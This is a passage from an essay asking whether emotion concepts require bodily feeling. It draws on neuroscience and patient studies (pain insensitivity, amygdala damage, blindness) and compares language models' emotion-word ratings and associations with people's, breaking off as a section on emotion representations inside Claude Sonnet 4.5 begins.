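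After each round, the participants counted their heartbeats. They also saw sets of three words and chose which of two words was closer in meaning to the third, for example whether "offence" or "friendship" was closer to "crime". Sixty sets named emotions, 60 concerned social life and 60 named objects. Other people had already rated how emotional and how social most of the sets were.

Stimulating the right insula, but not the left, made people worse at counting their heartbeats. Real stimulation did not slow responses to the emotion words as a group, compared with sham stimulation. But among the abstract words, people normally responded faster to more emotional or social ones, and stimulating the right insula removed this advantage. For each extra point on the seven-point emotion scale, people took about 4% longer after real stimulation than the sham results would predict. Stimulation had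 no such effect on words for objects.

Mancano and Papagno conclude that the right anterior insula "causally supports" the emotional and social side of word meaning. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that activity in the insula is only a side effect, but there are several reasons not to conclude that bodily feeling is part of emotion concepts:

- The effect was about as large for social content as for emotional content. The insula may therefore contribute something more general than the feel of an emotion, such as a sense of what is important.
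- The pulses also reached other regions. They were strongest, on average, in the inferior frontal gyrus, which Mancano's doctoral thesis links to the processing of abstract words. Statistical models based on the current in each of the two regions explained the results almost equally well.
- The same region may contain different groups of nerve cells for heartbeats and for words. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't tell these apart.

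The study also had only 25 participants. Its main test for emotional content gave a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, although an analysis based on the estimated strength of the current gave a clearer result.

Mancano reviewed 31 studies of how people with dementia understand concrete and abstract words. People with Alzheimer's disease often do better with concrete words, but this advantage disappeared or even reversed when the abstract words were about emotions. One explanation is that emotional responses survive relatively well in the early stages of the disease and help people retain the words. Among people with semantic dementia, some lost emotion words sooner than other abstract words, while others kept them better. The Alzheimer's results fit the idea that feeling supports emotion concepts, but feeling could do this without being part of the concepts.

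### From "usually contains" to "must contain"

Interfering with a brain region can show that the region contributes to understanding, but not that activity there is part of the concept. The experiment in which people repeated an emotion word until its meaning faded has the same limitation. More precise experiments could make it more likely that the activity is part of the concept by showing that the effect of interference is early, specific to one emotion and tied to that emotion's particular sensations. They still wouldn't show that the concept can't exist without that activity.

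The evidence so far makes it plausible that human emotion concepts usually contain some bodily content, or at least regularly use it, but offers little support for the claim that they must. The measured effects are mostly small and depend on the task. In Mancano and Papagno's experiment, people still chose the right word about 93% of the time across all conditions. If a concept of fear consisted entirely of re-enacted feelings, one might expect interference to do more than slow some answers down. A constructionist can fairly reply that the stimulation only weakened one region briefly and left a lifetime of memories in place.

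A better test would study people who have never had the relevant feeling but have normal language and general reasoning. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as having the concept, or either side could reinterpret the result afterwards. They could ask participants to sort written cases of the emotion, predict what people who feel it will do, and explain why. They could then compare these answers with the participants' answers to equally difficult questions about other abstract concepts.

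If these people did as well as everyone else, then, at least by that standard, emotion concepts would usually contain bodily feeling but would not have to. If they did badly on the emotion in question but knew the textbook facts and did well on the other concepts, that would be real support for the claim that bodily feeling is necessary. They might also do well with stories but badly with subtle or unfamiliar cases, which would fit the partial view.

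If people who had never had a feeling clearly failed to learn the concept of it, that would show only what humans need to learn the concept. As Chalmers argues about sensory concepts in general, it might be weak evidence about a thinker that learns differently. A clear success would be easier to interpret, because one person who has the concept without the feeling is enough to show that the feeling isn't necessary. There are some people who have never had a particular feeling, such as those with congenital analgesia, a rare condition, who have never felt physical pain.

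## Can people have the concept of a feeling they have never had?

People with congenital analgesia grow up hearing the word "pain" as often as anyone else, but they never feel pain themselves. Most researchers do not class pain as an emotion, but it is at least as bodily as fear. If people can learn what pain is without feeling it, that counts against the idea that a word for a feeling has no meaning for someone who has never felt it in their own body.

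### People who have never felt pain

In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006) examined six children from northern Pakistan with a genetic fault that probably keeps pain signals from reaching the brain. The children could feel touch, tickling, pressure and warmth. They noticed when a doctor squeezed an Achilles tendon but did not find it unpleasant. None knew what pain felt like, but the older ones knew what ought to hurt and acted as if they were in pain after football tackles.

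Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested this kind of knowledge in twelve patients who had felt no pain from injury since birth. The patients rated from 1 to 10 how much situations such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt, according to *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study (Neurocritic, 2006). Their ratings of how much other people would hurt did not differ from those of a control group. They were also about as likely as the controls to see pain in a face.

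The patients did differ from the controls when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a boxer badly spraining his ankle and a woman falling on a treadmill. The clips included no pained faces or cries. The patients gave lower ratings on average, disagreed with one another more, and found the clips less upsetting.

One explanation is that a reader can tell from a phrase like "a tooth drilled without a painkiller" what kind of event it describes, and the patients had spent their lives hearing what people say about such events. Nobody had told them how much that particular fall on the treadmill hurt, while the controls could draw on their own falls. The patients had the knowledge that people pass on in words but did worse where personal experience would have helped, which is roughly what both the partial view and the graded version of the hollow view predict.

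The questionnaire provides limited evidence, however. With only twelve patients, the study could easily have missed a small difference, and people can learn that dental drilling is worse than a mosquito bite without ever having felt pain. The ratings also didn't test whether patients could explain why something hurts or predict what a person in pain would do next.

The patients' judgments of pain were closely related to their scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, but the controls' judgments were not. Danziger and colleagues concluded that a patient with enough empathy can fully recognise other people's suffering, while less empathetic patients may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing. If so, someone who has never felt pain is likely, but not certain, to underestimate it in others.

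Danziger and two other researchers later scanned the brains of patients who were watching people in pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded in patients and controls alike. Many researchers think such activity occurs because observers re-enact their own pain, but these patients had no pain from injuries to re-enact. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another proposal, that these regions respond to anything important, not to pain in particular. Mancano and Papagno's results with magnetic pulses also left this possibility open.

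The Psychologist also reports that patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in brain regions that help people take someone else's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that the patients were compensating for being unable to simulate the sensory side of pain. They may therefore have reached similar judgments to other people in a different way. If having a concept depends on what someone can do with it and not on how they do it, this difference would not count against the patients having the concept of pain.

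Some people with the condition doubt that they understand pain at all. In Macmillan's book excerpt *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man called Paul says, "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." The excerpt describes him as having no concept of what pain is. But Paul also remembers breaking his own fingers as a child because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner, and says that no normal child would dream of doing that. He evidently knows that other children would find it agonising. He doesn't know what the agony feels like, just as Mary doesn't know what red looks like, but saying that he has no concept of pain ignores most of what people use the concept for.

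Pain also guides people's own behaviour, and words are only sometimes an adequate substitute. Cox and colleagues first learned of the condition from a Pakistani boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died after jumping off a roof. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British five-year-old who still has no normal reaction to injury but no longer bites her fingers, because adults "taught and reasoned with" her.

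### A woman who rarely feels fear

The best-known case for fear is a woman researchers call S.M. A rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed nearly all of her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that helps people react to threats. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) describe how they tried to frighten her. They took her to a pet shop, where she held a snake for more than three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked fifteen times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes. In a haunted house, she laughed at the actors and scared one of them by poking the actor in the head.

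Frightening films did not frighten her either, but other films made her sad, disgusted, angry or happy. She said the frightening ones would probably scare most people. Feinstein and colleagues take this as evidence that her lack of fear doesn't come from failing to understand the concept.

An earlier study, *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995), found that S.M. could say what frightens people, such as threats and being alone in a dark alley at night. She knew that frightened people have pounding hearts and may scream or try to run. She also sorted 28 emotion adjectives into groups as other people do, putting "afraid", "scared", "worried", "terrified" and "alarmed" together.

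But S.M. could not imagine a frightened face. She drew five other expressions skilfully. For fear, after several failed attempts, she drew a cowering figure with its hair standing on end, the only drawing that did not show the face from the front. She said she didn't know what an afraid face would look like. Adolphs and colleagues concluded that she could use many important parts of the concept of fear as long as they could be put into words, though they could not test every part.

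Later work found that she had trouble with words too. In *A Role for the Human Amygdala in Recognizing Emotional Arousal From Unpleasant Stimuli*, Adolphs and two colleagues tested how well she judged two dimensions of affect, pleasantness and arousal. She correctly recognised whether faces, words and sentences were pleasant or unpleasant, but was impaired at recognising how much arousal the unpleasant ones would cause, especially those about fear and anger.

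The study's explanation for this is that the amygdala is involved in knowing how arousing unpleasant emotions are. Another possibility is that verbal knowledge of fear decays without the feeling, which would support the hollow view. That is less likely given that the pain patients, who had never felt pain from an injury, still judged its intensity normally from written descriptions. S.M. also did badly on anger, which she does feel. The amygdala explanation fits both facts better.

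S.M. has felt fear. National Geographic's *Meet the woman without fear* reports that she remembers being scared of the dark as a small child, and being "gut-wrenching scared" when a large Doberman pinned her in a corner. Adolphs and colleagues thought it likely that she had formed a normal concept of fear before the disease damaged her brain. What she can say about fear therefore shows at most that someone can keep the concept for decades with little new fear to sustain it. A constructionist can say that her childhood memories still bind the concept together.

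S.M. can still feel fear. Feinstein (2013) reports in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* that she and two other women with amygdala damage all panicked when they inhaled a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can make people feel that they are suffocating. Only three of twelve healthy participants panicked, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). Many of the healthy participants started sweating and their hearts sped up before the test, but the three women showed no fear until they inhaled the gas.

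Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) describes this as S.M.'s first fear since childhood. All three women said they had been scared of suffocating and dying. They described the sensations as completely new and called them "panic". Like Irene, the ice scientist in Goldie's example, they already had a word for the feeling and could apply it when the feeling came. This would be a much better test if the women had never been afraid before, but S.M., at least, had felt fear as a child.

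Researchers also disagree about how little fear S.M. feels in ordinary life. Barrett, in *Patient SM*, her online notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, points out that S.M. says she worries, avoids breaking the law for fear of getting into trouble, and stays away from dentists because of past pain. Barrett adds that S.M. can identify a frightened face if told to look at the eyes, and can recognise fear in voices and posture. If Barrett is right, S.M. feels more fear, and understands it better, than the early studies suggested. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally.

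S.M.'s case most clearly shows a gap between stating what is dangerous and acting on it. For years she told researchers that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them. In BrainFacts' *No Fear*, Daniel Tranel, who has studied her for decades, says she can reason sensibly on paper about why she should not walk into a nest of drug smugglers, but does not behave appropriately when a real danger appears. Barrett and Lida hold that an emotion concept is for running one's own body, and on that view S.M. has lost a large part of the concept of fear. If the concept is instead for sorting, predicting and understanding cases, her behavior mostly reflects a failure of something other than the concept.

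### People who cannot tell what they feel

Alexithymia is difficulty in recognising one's own feelings. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether someone is often confused about which emotion they are feeling. If the concept of fear depends on recognising one's own fear, people who are bad at recognising it should also understand the word "fear" less well.

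Richard Lane and colleagues found some evidence of this in 1996. They asked people to match sentences about emotional situations with emotion words, and to match faces with scenes, which required no words. People with high alexithymia scores did worse on both tasks, so their difficulty is not just in finding words for feelings they have already recognised.

This association is hard to interpret. Unclear feelings might leave a person with poor emotion concepts, but on the constructionist account, poor concepts would also leave her with unclear feelings. A third factor, such as growing up in a family that rarely discussed emotions, could cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who differed in how clearly they felt emotions but were equally good with other abstract words and had heard the same amount about emotions.

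Even a clear result from people with alexithymia would be weak evidence about a thinker with no feelings. Someone with alexithymia may notice that her stomach hurts before an exam and not realise that she is nervous. She has the bodily feeling and knows the word, but doesn't connect them.

### What blind people know about emotion and colour

Blind people cannot see a scowl or a trembling hand, but they feel anger and fear like anyone else. Studies of emotion in blind people can therefore show only the effects of not seeing the outward signs of emotions, not the effects of never having the feelings. *Embodied language of emotions* reports telephone interviews with 126 Italians: 31 blind from birth, 32 who became blind later, 32 with impaired vision and 31 sighted. The researchers asked where in the body each person felt 15 emotions, and encouraged them to recall occasions when they had felt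 them.

The four groups gave very similar answers, with correlations above 0.79 between every pair. The researchers then compared the answers with a simple text model, which measured how closely the names of emotions and body parts were related in Italian writing. The correlation with the model was 0.29 for sighted people and between 0.37 and 0.40 for the other three groups. The researchers suggest that language partly makes up for not seeing other people's expressions. In a second analysis, which accounted for repeated emotions and body parts, only people blind from birth differed reliably from sighted people.

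The much higher agreement among the groups may be more revealing. This text model captured only part of what leads blind and sighted Italians to say they feel an emotion in the same place. The rest could come from having similar bodies, or from shared language that such a simple model misses, including sayings about broken hearts and cold feet, so the study can't show how much of the agreement depends on feeling.

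Colour is a harder test, since people born blind have never experienced it. John Locke told of a studious blind man who decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet, and writers have used the story ever since to show how little words can convey. However, *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes blind people's concepts in general as strongly resembling those of sighted people, even for things that people typically learn about by sight.

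Marina Bedny's research group found in 2021 that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but made similar inferences about why things have the colours they do. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. A stop sign's colour helps drivers recognise it, whereas a car works equally well in any colour. Both groups also extended this reasoning to objects the researchers had invented. The blind participants had apparently learned a theory of colour without some of the facts that sighted children learn by looking.

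In 2020, Yanchao Bi and her colleagues reported that some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while a region in the left anterior temporal lobe supported it in both sighted people and people blind from an early age. They concluded that the brain holds at least two forms of knowledge, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning. If emotion knowledge is organised in the same way, most people's knowledge of fear also includes a form that does not depend on the feeling. Bi's experiments were about colour, so they do not establish that it is.

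### The argument from neighbouring feelings

A defender of the hollow view has a good reply to most of these cases, which is that people who have never felt pain have had many other feelings. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity to pain* reports that such people have a full normal range of emotions, including painful ones, and can tell that spicy food is "hot". Someone who has grieved and has felt firm pressure on her foot can combine the two to imagine a feeling in her foot as unpleasant as grief. In the eighteenth century, David Hume similarly thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could form an idea of the missing shade from its neighbours.

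*Tension type headache as unique pain* describes a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain whose only known pain was a headache brought on by bereavement. The condition may block the usual signals of injury but leave much of the brain's machinery for pain intact.

A text-trained model has no similar feelings to compare with pain, so telling it that pain is like grief in the foot would only teach it more about how the words are related. The human cases can't show whether the patients learned about pain from words alone or from words combined with similar feelings of their own, whereas the model can learn only from words.

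But neighbouring feelings don't explain everything. The pain patients could draw on grief and a sense of pressure as easily when they judged the video clips as when they read the questionnaire, yet these feelings did not help them judge the clips as other people did. And people born blind have no neighbouring colours. They could compare red to warmth, as Locke's blind man compared scarlet to a trumpet, but that would not help them work out why stop signs are all the same colour and cars aren't. That inference depends on knowing what people use colours for. Blind people learn this without any sensation that resembles colour, though partly by acting in the world, which a text-trained model has never done.

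These cases count most strongly against a strict form of the all-or-nothing view, which holds that understanding a word for a feeling requires having had that feeling. The pain patients judged written cases of pain normally without ever having felt it. A defender could deny that this is enough for a concept of pain, but would then have to say what sorting and predicting cases requires other than knowing how pain feels. She could also object that pain is easier to learn about than fear because it usually has an obvious cause, such as a burn or a cut. That objection is fair, since constructionists think words matter most for categories whose cases have little in common, and no study here involves people who have never been afraid.

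Alternatively, she could require only that a thinker has had some feelings, of any kind. The pain patients, S.M. and people with alexithymia all meet that condition, so they aren't counterexamples. But she would then have to give up the idea that the word "fear" works by binding bodily instances of fear, and explain in some other way why feeling grief or hunger should help make a word about fear meaningful. No human case can test this requirement directly, because everyone who learns a language has already been hungry, comforted and upset.

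## What text-trained models get right and wrong about emotion words

Language models come much closer than any person to learning about emotions from words alone, and researchers can give them the same questionnaires as people. Large models answer much as people do when a question names a feature, such as how pleasant a word is, but models and people give very different lists when asked for whatever a word brings to mind.

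Most of these studies cover words in general, not just emotion words, and many of the models they tested also learned from images. Their evidence about emotion concepts in text-trained models is therefore often indirect.

### Rating words

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 English words, using the instructions given to people in two large surveys. Some questions were about emotion, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad. Others were about how much one experiences the thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, or by moving parts of the body.

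The researchers then compared how people and each model ranked the words, using a score where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For pleasantness, both models scored above 0.90. For movements of the foot and leg, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58. Across all the sensory and movement questions, the median was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4, compared with 0.64 and 0.77 for the other questions. The title of the 2025 journal version summarizes this result: *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

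Constructionists treat pleasantness as one of the two parts of affect, which they trace to the state of the body. Yet the models match pleasantness best, probably because writers make it obvious whether they are describing something good or bad.

Interoception is a harder test, and the larger models do surprisingly well on it. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of bodily sensation agreed with individual people's about as closely as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5's did not. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, report figures for bodily sensation from a similar test with 3,611 words:

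| Who rated the words | Kinds of input | Agreement with people | Average rating (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 0.549 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text, images, sound, video | 0.549 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | Text, images | 0.660 | 1.64 |
| GPT-4o | Text, images, sound, video | 0.725 | 1.92 |
| People | | 0.707, between groups of ten | 1.07 |

GPT-3.5, the only text-trained model in the table, did no worse than GPT-4o-mini, a small model that also takes images and sound. The larger models did better, which suggests that size matters more here than pictures. None of the four received signals from inside a body, so GPT-4o must have learned which words go with bodily sensations from what people write, and perhaps from what they say and show. On average, all four models rated words as more bodily than people did. Their agreement scores don't reflect this because they depend only on how the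 words rank.

Xu and colleagues suspected that training on images explained much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, since it improved most on questions related to vision. Later results make this doubtful. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's visual ratings of words matched people's less closely than GPT-4's did. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models and found that those that accept images did no better on visual ratings. It also found that models matched people less well on all the senses, including interoception, than on features such as pleasantness. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B, rated "lemon" 0.01 out of 5 for taste, while people rated it 4.45. GPT-4o, which also has no sense of taste, rated it 4.49.

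Some of the models' errors in Lee and colleagues' study concern emotion directly. People and models both gave high bodily ratings to words that name emotions, such as "disgust" and "distress". But GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave high ratings to words that only evoke emotions, such as "burden" and "poem", which people rated much lower. People gave higher ratings than the models to "leukemia" and "rabies". Lee and colleagues suggest that people thought of pain or fear, while the models relied on definitions.

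### Listing what comes to mind

A rating question names the feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared rating questions with a task that names no feature. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions included an example, "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". They compared the models' lists with those that ten people per word had given in an earlier study of German words.

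The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds. "Hug" is sensorimotor because people can see and feel it, "friends" is social, and "joy" is an internal state. "Sun" is a verbal association because it is linked to sympathy by theme or symbolism but does not describe it. A language model did most of the sorting, and when the researchers re-sorted some answers by hand, the results hardly changed.

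| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated, between groups) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The last column measures whether people and models gave each kind of answer for the same words. A model could list as many internal states as people do, but for "theory" rather than "adventure". For each of the four kinds of answer, the researchers correlated its share of people's answers with its share of the model's across words, then averaged the results. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only about 0.38. Larger models were not reliably better, and the leading models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

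A second experiment used the words and human answers from Kelly and colleagues' feature-listing study. On 235 abstract words, about half of them emotion words, the best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

The same 21 models did much better at rating. They scored 751 nouns on 14 features by rating their agreement with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. The two tasks used different sets of words, so the researchers also compared results on the 93 words the tasks shared and on the kinds of content both covered. On average, the models reached 78% of the human figure when rating and 32% when listing.

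This is strong evidence that models can recognise a feature when someone names it and still fail to mention it when people would. It is weaker evidence about emotion concepts in particular:

- Most of the words in the first experiment, such as "justice" and "theory", don't name emotions. The second experiment combined emotion words with other abstract words, so its main result can't show whether models do better or worse on "fear" than on "equality".
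- "Internal states" here means emotions, motives and thoughts. A pounding heart could easily count as sensorimotor, and the models listed roughly as many sensorimotor properties as people did. None of the 14 rating questions was about sensations inside the body.
- The models also differed from people on concrete words, where they scored between 0.36 and 0.53 and people scored 0.92. The researchers describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but models may simply make lists differently from people, whatever the word.

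### Why the lists differ

Even when Chlapanis and colleagues allowed three leading models longer lists, of up to twelve properties per word, internal states made up about half as large a share of the models' lists as of people's, or less.

The researchers also changed the instructions. When they told the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing, agreement with people fell for all three. When they asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 but hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may therefore come from how a model interprets its task.

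Training on images didn't help either. Versions of two Qwen3 models that also accept images did slightly worse than the text-only versions. The versions may differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, explains some of the gap. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two models before and after it, using the same prompt. Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 0.41 to 0.37, and Qwen3 8B's fell from 0.45 to 0.36. Both models also listed fewer internal states after post-training. The models have no body at either stage, so the lack of one can't explain this part of the gap. Companies train chatbots to give informative answers, which may make them respond more like reference books.

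The comparison is imperfect because models without post-training follow instructions poorly. The researchers had to show them three worked examples, and the choice of examples can affect the answers. Even before post-training, both models were far from the human figure, and more than 40% of their answers were verbal associations.

The rest of the gap could come from models having no feelings, but it could also come from what writers leave out. Someone in an experiment who reads "exam" may think of dread at once. An article about exams is more likely to mention dates and marks, because its author wants to inform readers and can assume they know how exams feel. A model that learned from such articles would list dates and marks too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model on a large number of people's spontaneous associations and test it on new words.

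### Information that is present but little used

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. To find relevant features, they gave the models sentences with the last word missing and recorded which features were active as the model was about to supply it. In one sentence, friends jump out of the dark to cheer up someone who thinks they have forgotten her birthday, and the missing word is "surprise".

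The researchers then measured these features when the model was about to list properties of other words, and compared the measurements with people's ratings of the same words. For most kinds of content, the best feature's correlation with the ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. One feature in the smaller model, which responded to emotions and motives, had a correlation of 0.65.

The prompts in this test did not mention emotion, yet information about how emotional a word is still seems to be active in the model. It has too little influence on the list, however. When the researchers strengthened a feature for internal states, the share of answers naming such states rose by about nine percentage points. They call these results exploratory because both models come from one family and the features also respond to some unrelated words.

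### Too little variety within each emotion

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tests whether models capture how much cases of the same emotion vary, using 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. The researchers asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine being in a scenario and feeling a particular emotion, then rate the situation on 17 qualities, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

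The 17 ratings place each scenario as a point in 17 dimensions, so each emotion forms a cloud of points. The models arranged the emotions broadly as people did, but in all eight models the clouds were tighter and further apart than in people. The researchers trained a simple program to guess the emotion from the ratings alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. Ratings from two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, varied least within each emotion.

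Some of the variety in the human ratings is disagreement between people, since only about four people rated each scenario and they agreed only modestly. The researchers report that their results hold after allowing for this noise. They also found that people differed in consistent ways, so the disagreement isn't just carelessness.

This result complicates the idea that descriptions of an emotion can replace bodily instances of it. The models were trained on a huge number of accounts of fear, but they treat cases of fear as more alike than people do. They seem to have something closer to a single best example than to the varied collection constructionists expect. They may have learned the summary of fear that speakers of a language share, which Kelly and colleagues' feature lists may also reflect.

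Olmo 3, a model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, showed too little variety within each emotion early in training and at every later stage. The sharp separation between emotions appeared only after a middle stage with a lot of material about reasoning. Post-training didn't change either pattern much. Having no body may contribute to the lack of variety, but it can't explain why the sharp separation appears partway through training.

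### English and Korean emotion concepts

Models can also get emotions wrong because they have learned mostly from one language. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotions. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.72. English speakers rated guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did, but rated happiness and regret as less alike.

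GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered the same questions in English and Korean. Their English ratings correlated at 0.91 and 0.93 with those of English speakers. Their Korean ratings still correlated more strongly with those of English speakers (0.88 for both models) than with those of Korean speakers (0.75 and 0.77).

English and Korean speakers have the same kind of body, so most of the differences between them presumably come from language and culture. A model could in principle learn those differences from enough Korean text. The models' failure to match Korean speakers more closely is therefore weak evidence that models need bodily feelings, and better evidence that English dominated their training. The researchers chose the emotions in English and then translated them, which may have made the two groups look more alike than they are.

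### Watching clips and reading about them

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that accepts video with a language-only model, using 2,180 short clips that evoke different emotions. Qwen2-VL received the clips themselves, while Llama-3.1 received written descriptions of them. From each set of three clips, each model picked the one whose emotional effect was least like that of the other two. According to Xinhua's *Researchers find multimodal large language models spontaneously form human-like "emotion maps"* (2026), earlier studies had mostly asked models to label or rate videos directly, which can limit the results to labels from their training.

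From millions of these choices, the researchers calculated 30 numbers for each clip, so that clips the model treated as similar had similar numbers. The resulting maps grouped clips by emotion, with gradual transitions, such as from amusing clips to frightening ones. A simple program then used each map to guess the main emotion people had reported for a clip, with three guesses among 34 emotions. It was right 72% of the time with the language-only model's map, which was based on written descriptions, and 70% of the time with the other model's map, which was based on the clips themselves.

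Brain activity in five people who had watched the clips matched the map from the model given those clips more closely than it matched the language-only model's map or maps based on people's own ratings. Du and colleagues concluded that learning from sensory data is critical for representing emotion the way the brain does.

That conclusion is too strong. Qwen2-VL processed the same clips that the people in the scanner watched, while Llama-3.1 received only short descriptions, which leave out most of what a face or a sudden movement conveys. A person who had read only the descriptions might also have matched the viewers' brain activity less well, despite having normal emotion concepts.

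The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2026, Xinhua reports. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* adds 30,000 choices by 100 people and makes a more cautious claim about the brain scans, that the model's map predicts activity in certain regions at least as well as people's ratings do.

### Knowing about feelings and thinking of them

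Each view can explain why models do well when someone asks about feelings but seldom mention them otherwise.

A defender of the all-or-nothing version of the hollow view can say that listing shows what a concept brings to mind, and that for models this is mostly other words. The models' lists look like they come from the quick word associations in Barsalou's later theory, without the slower re-enactment. But the models also list some internal states, which the defender has to dismiss as mere words too. If every possible list would count as mere words, the experiment can't support the view.

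The partial view and the graded version of the hollow view fit the ratings better, since both allow that models have some of what people know about emotions. But neither alone explains the difference between the tasks, because a model that only lacked information about feelings should do badly at rating too.

Bodily feeling may affect what people think of first more than what they know. A person who has dreaded exams will think of dread when she sees the word "exam". A model may have learned the same association, but with nothing to make it stand out. This would fit Mancano and Papagno's finding that stimulating the right insula removed people's usual speed advantage for emotional words but left them able to understand the words. This is a guess, however, and the effect of post-training shows that feelings can become less prominent in a model's answers for other reasons.

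Someone who thinks competent use is enough will care whether the model can sort, predict and understand cases, not whether it can list properties of single nouns. But people often have to understand emotions without a prompt. If a friend writes that her doctor wants to see her again tomorrow, nobody asks the reader to rate how far the message relates to fear. A model that could give that rating but linked the message to fear only when asked would have a concept of limited use. S.M., the woman with amygdala damage, has a similar gap between what she can say about danger and what she does when she meets it.

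*Too Categorical to be Human* includes a result closer to this kind of use. When the researchers removed the emotion's name from the scenarios, the models' descriptions pointed to a different emotion from the intended one 47% of the time. This figure is hard to judge because several of the 15 emotions overlap, and there is no human figure to compare it with, since the people in the study always saw the emotion's name.

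If deference is enough for having a concept, neither task matters much to whether a model has one. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis even though he was wrong about where it occurs. A model could likewise have the concept of fear even if it gives odd lists, as long as it uses the word as its community does and accepts correction.

### Why matching ratings can't settle the question

A model can match people's ratings without producing them the way people do. Lee and colleagues point out that "coffee" often appears near "aroma" and "drink", so a model could work out from text alone that coffee has a strong smell and taste. The surveys are also public, so a model's training data may include some of the ratings.

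Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a small program to predict people's sensory ratings from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The program then rated invented words, and gave "caeduseousness" a high score for sensations inside the body. The researchers also asked 281 students which of several invented words related most to each sense. For sensations inside the body, the correlation between the program's scores and how often students chose each word was 0.73, higher than for any other sense or part of the body.

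Nobody has a concept of caeduseousness, so the agreement must come from something else, probably spelling. Students chose words containing "tion" more often than chance, and many English words for abstract things end that way, such as "frustration" and "devotion". The result shows that people and a program can agree closely about bodily sensation when neither has any relevant experience or knowledge to draw on. It doesn't show that ratings of real words are equally uninformed, because a word like "fear" has a meaning, and a model has learned a great deal about how people use it.

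Poor agreement with human ratings doesn't show that a model lacks an emotion concept. Korean speakers have emotion concepts, but their ratings of how similar emotions are match English speakers' ratings less closely than GPT-4o's do.

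## What emotion representations do inside a language model

Questionnaires show only how a model answers. To find out whether anything inside it functions as an emotion concept, researchers have to identify the internal activity that accompanies an emotion, change it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, did this with the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time.

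Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training tasks involved images, so it is not strictly a text-trained model, but it has never received signals from inside a body.

### How to find an emotion vector

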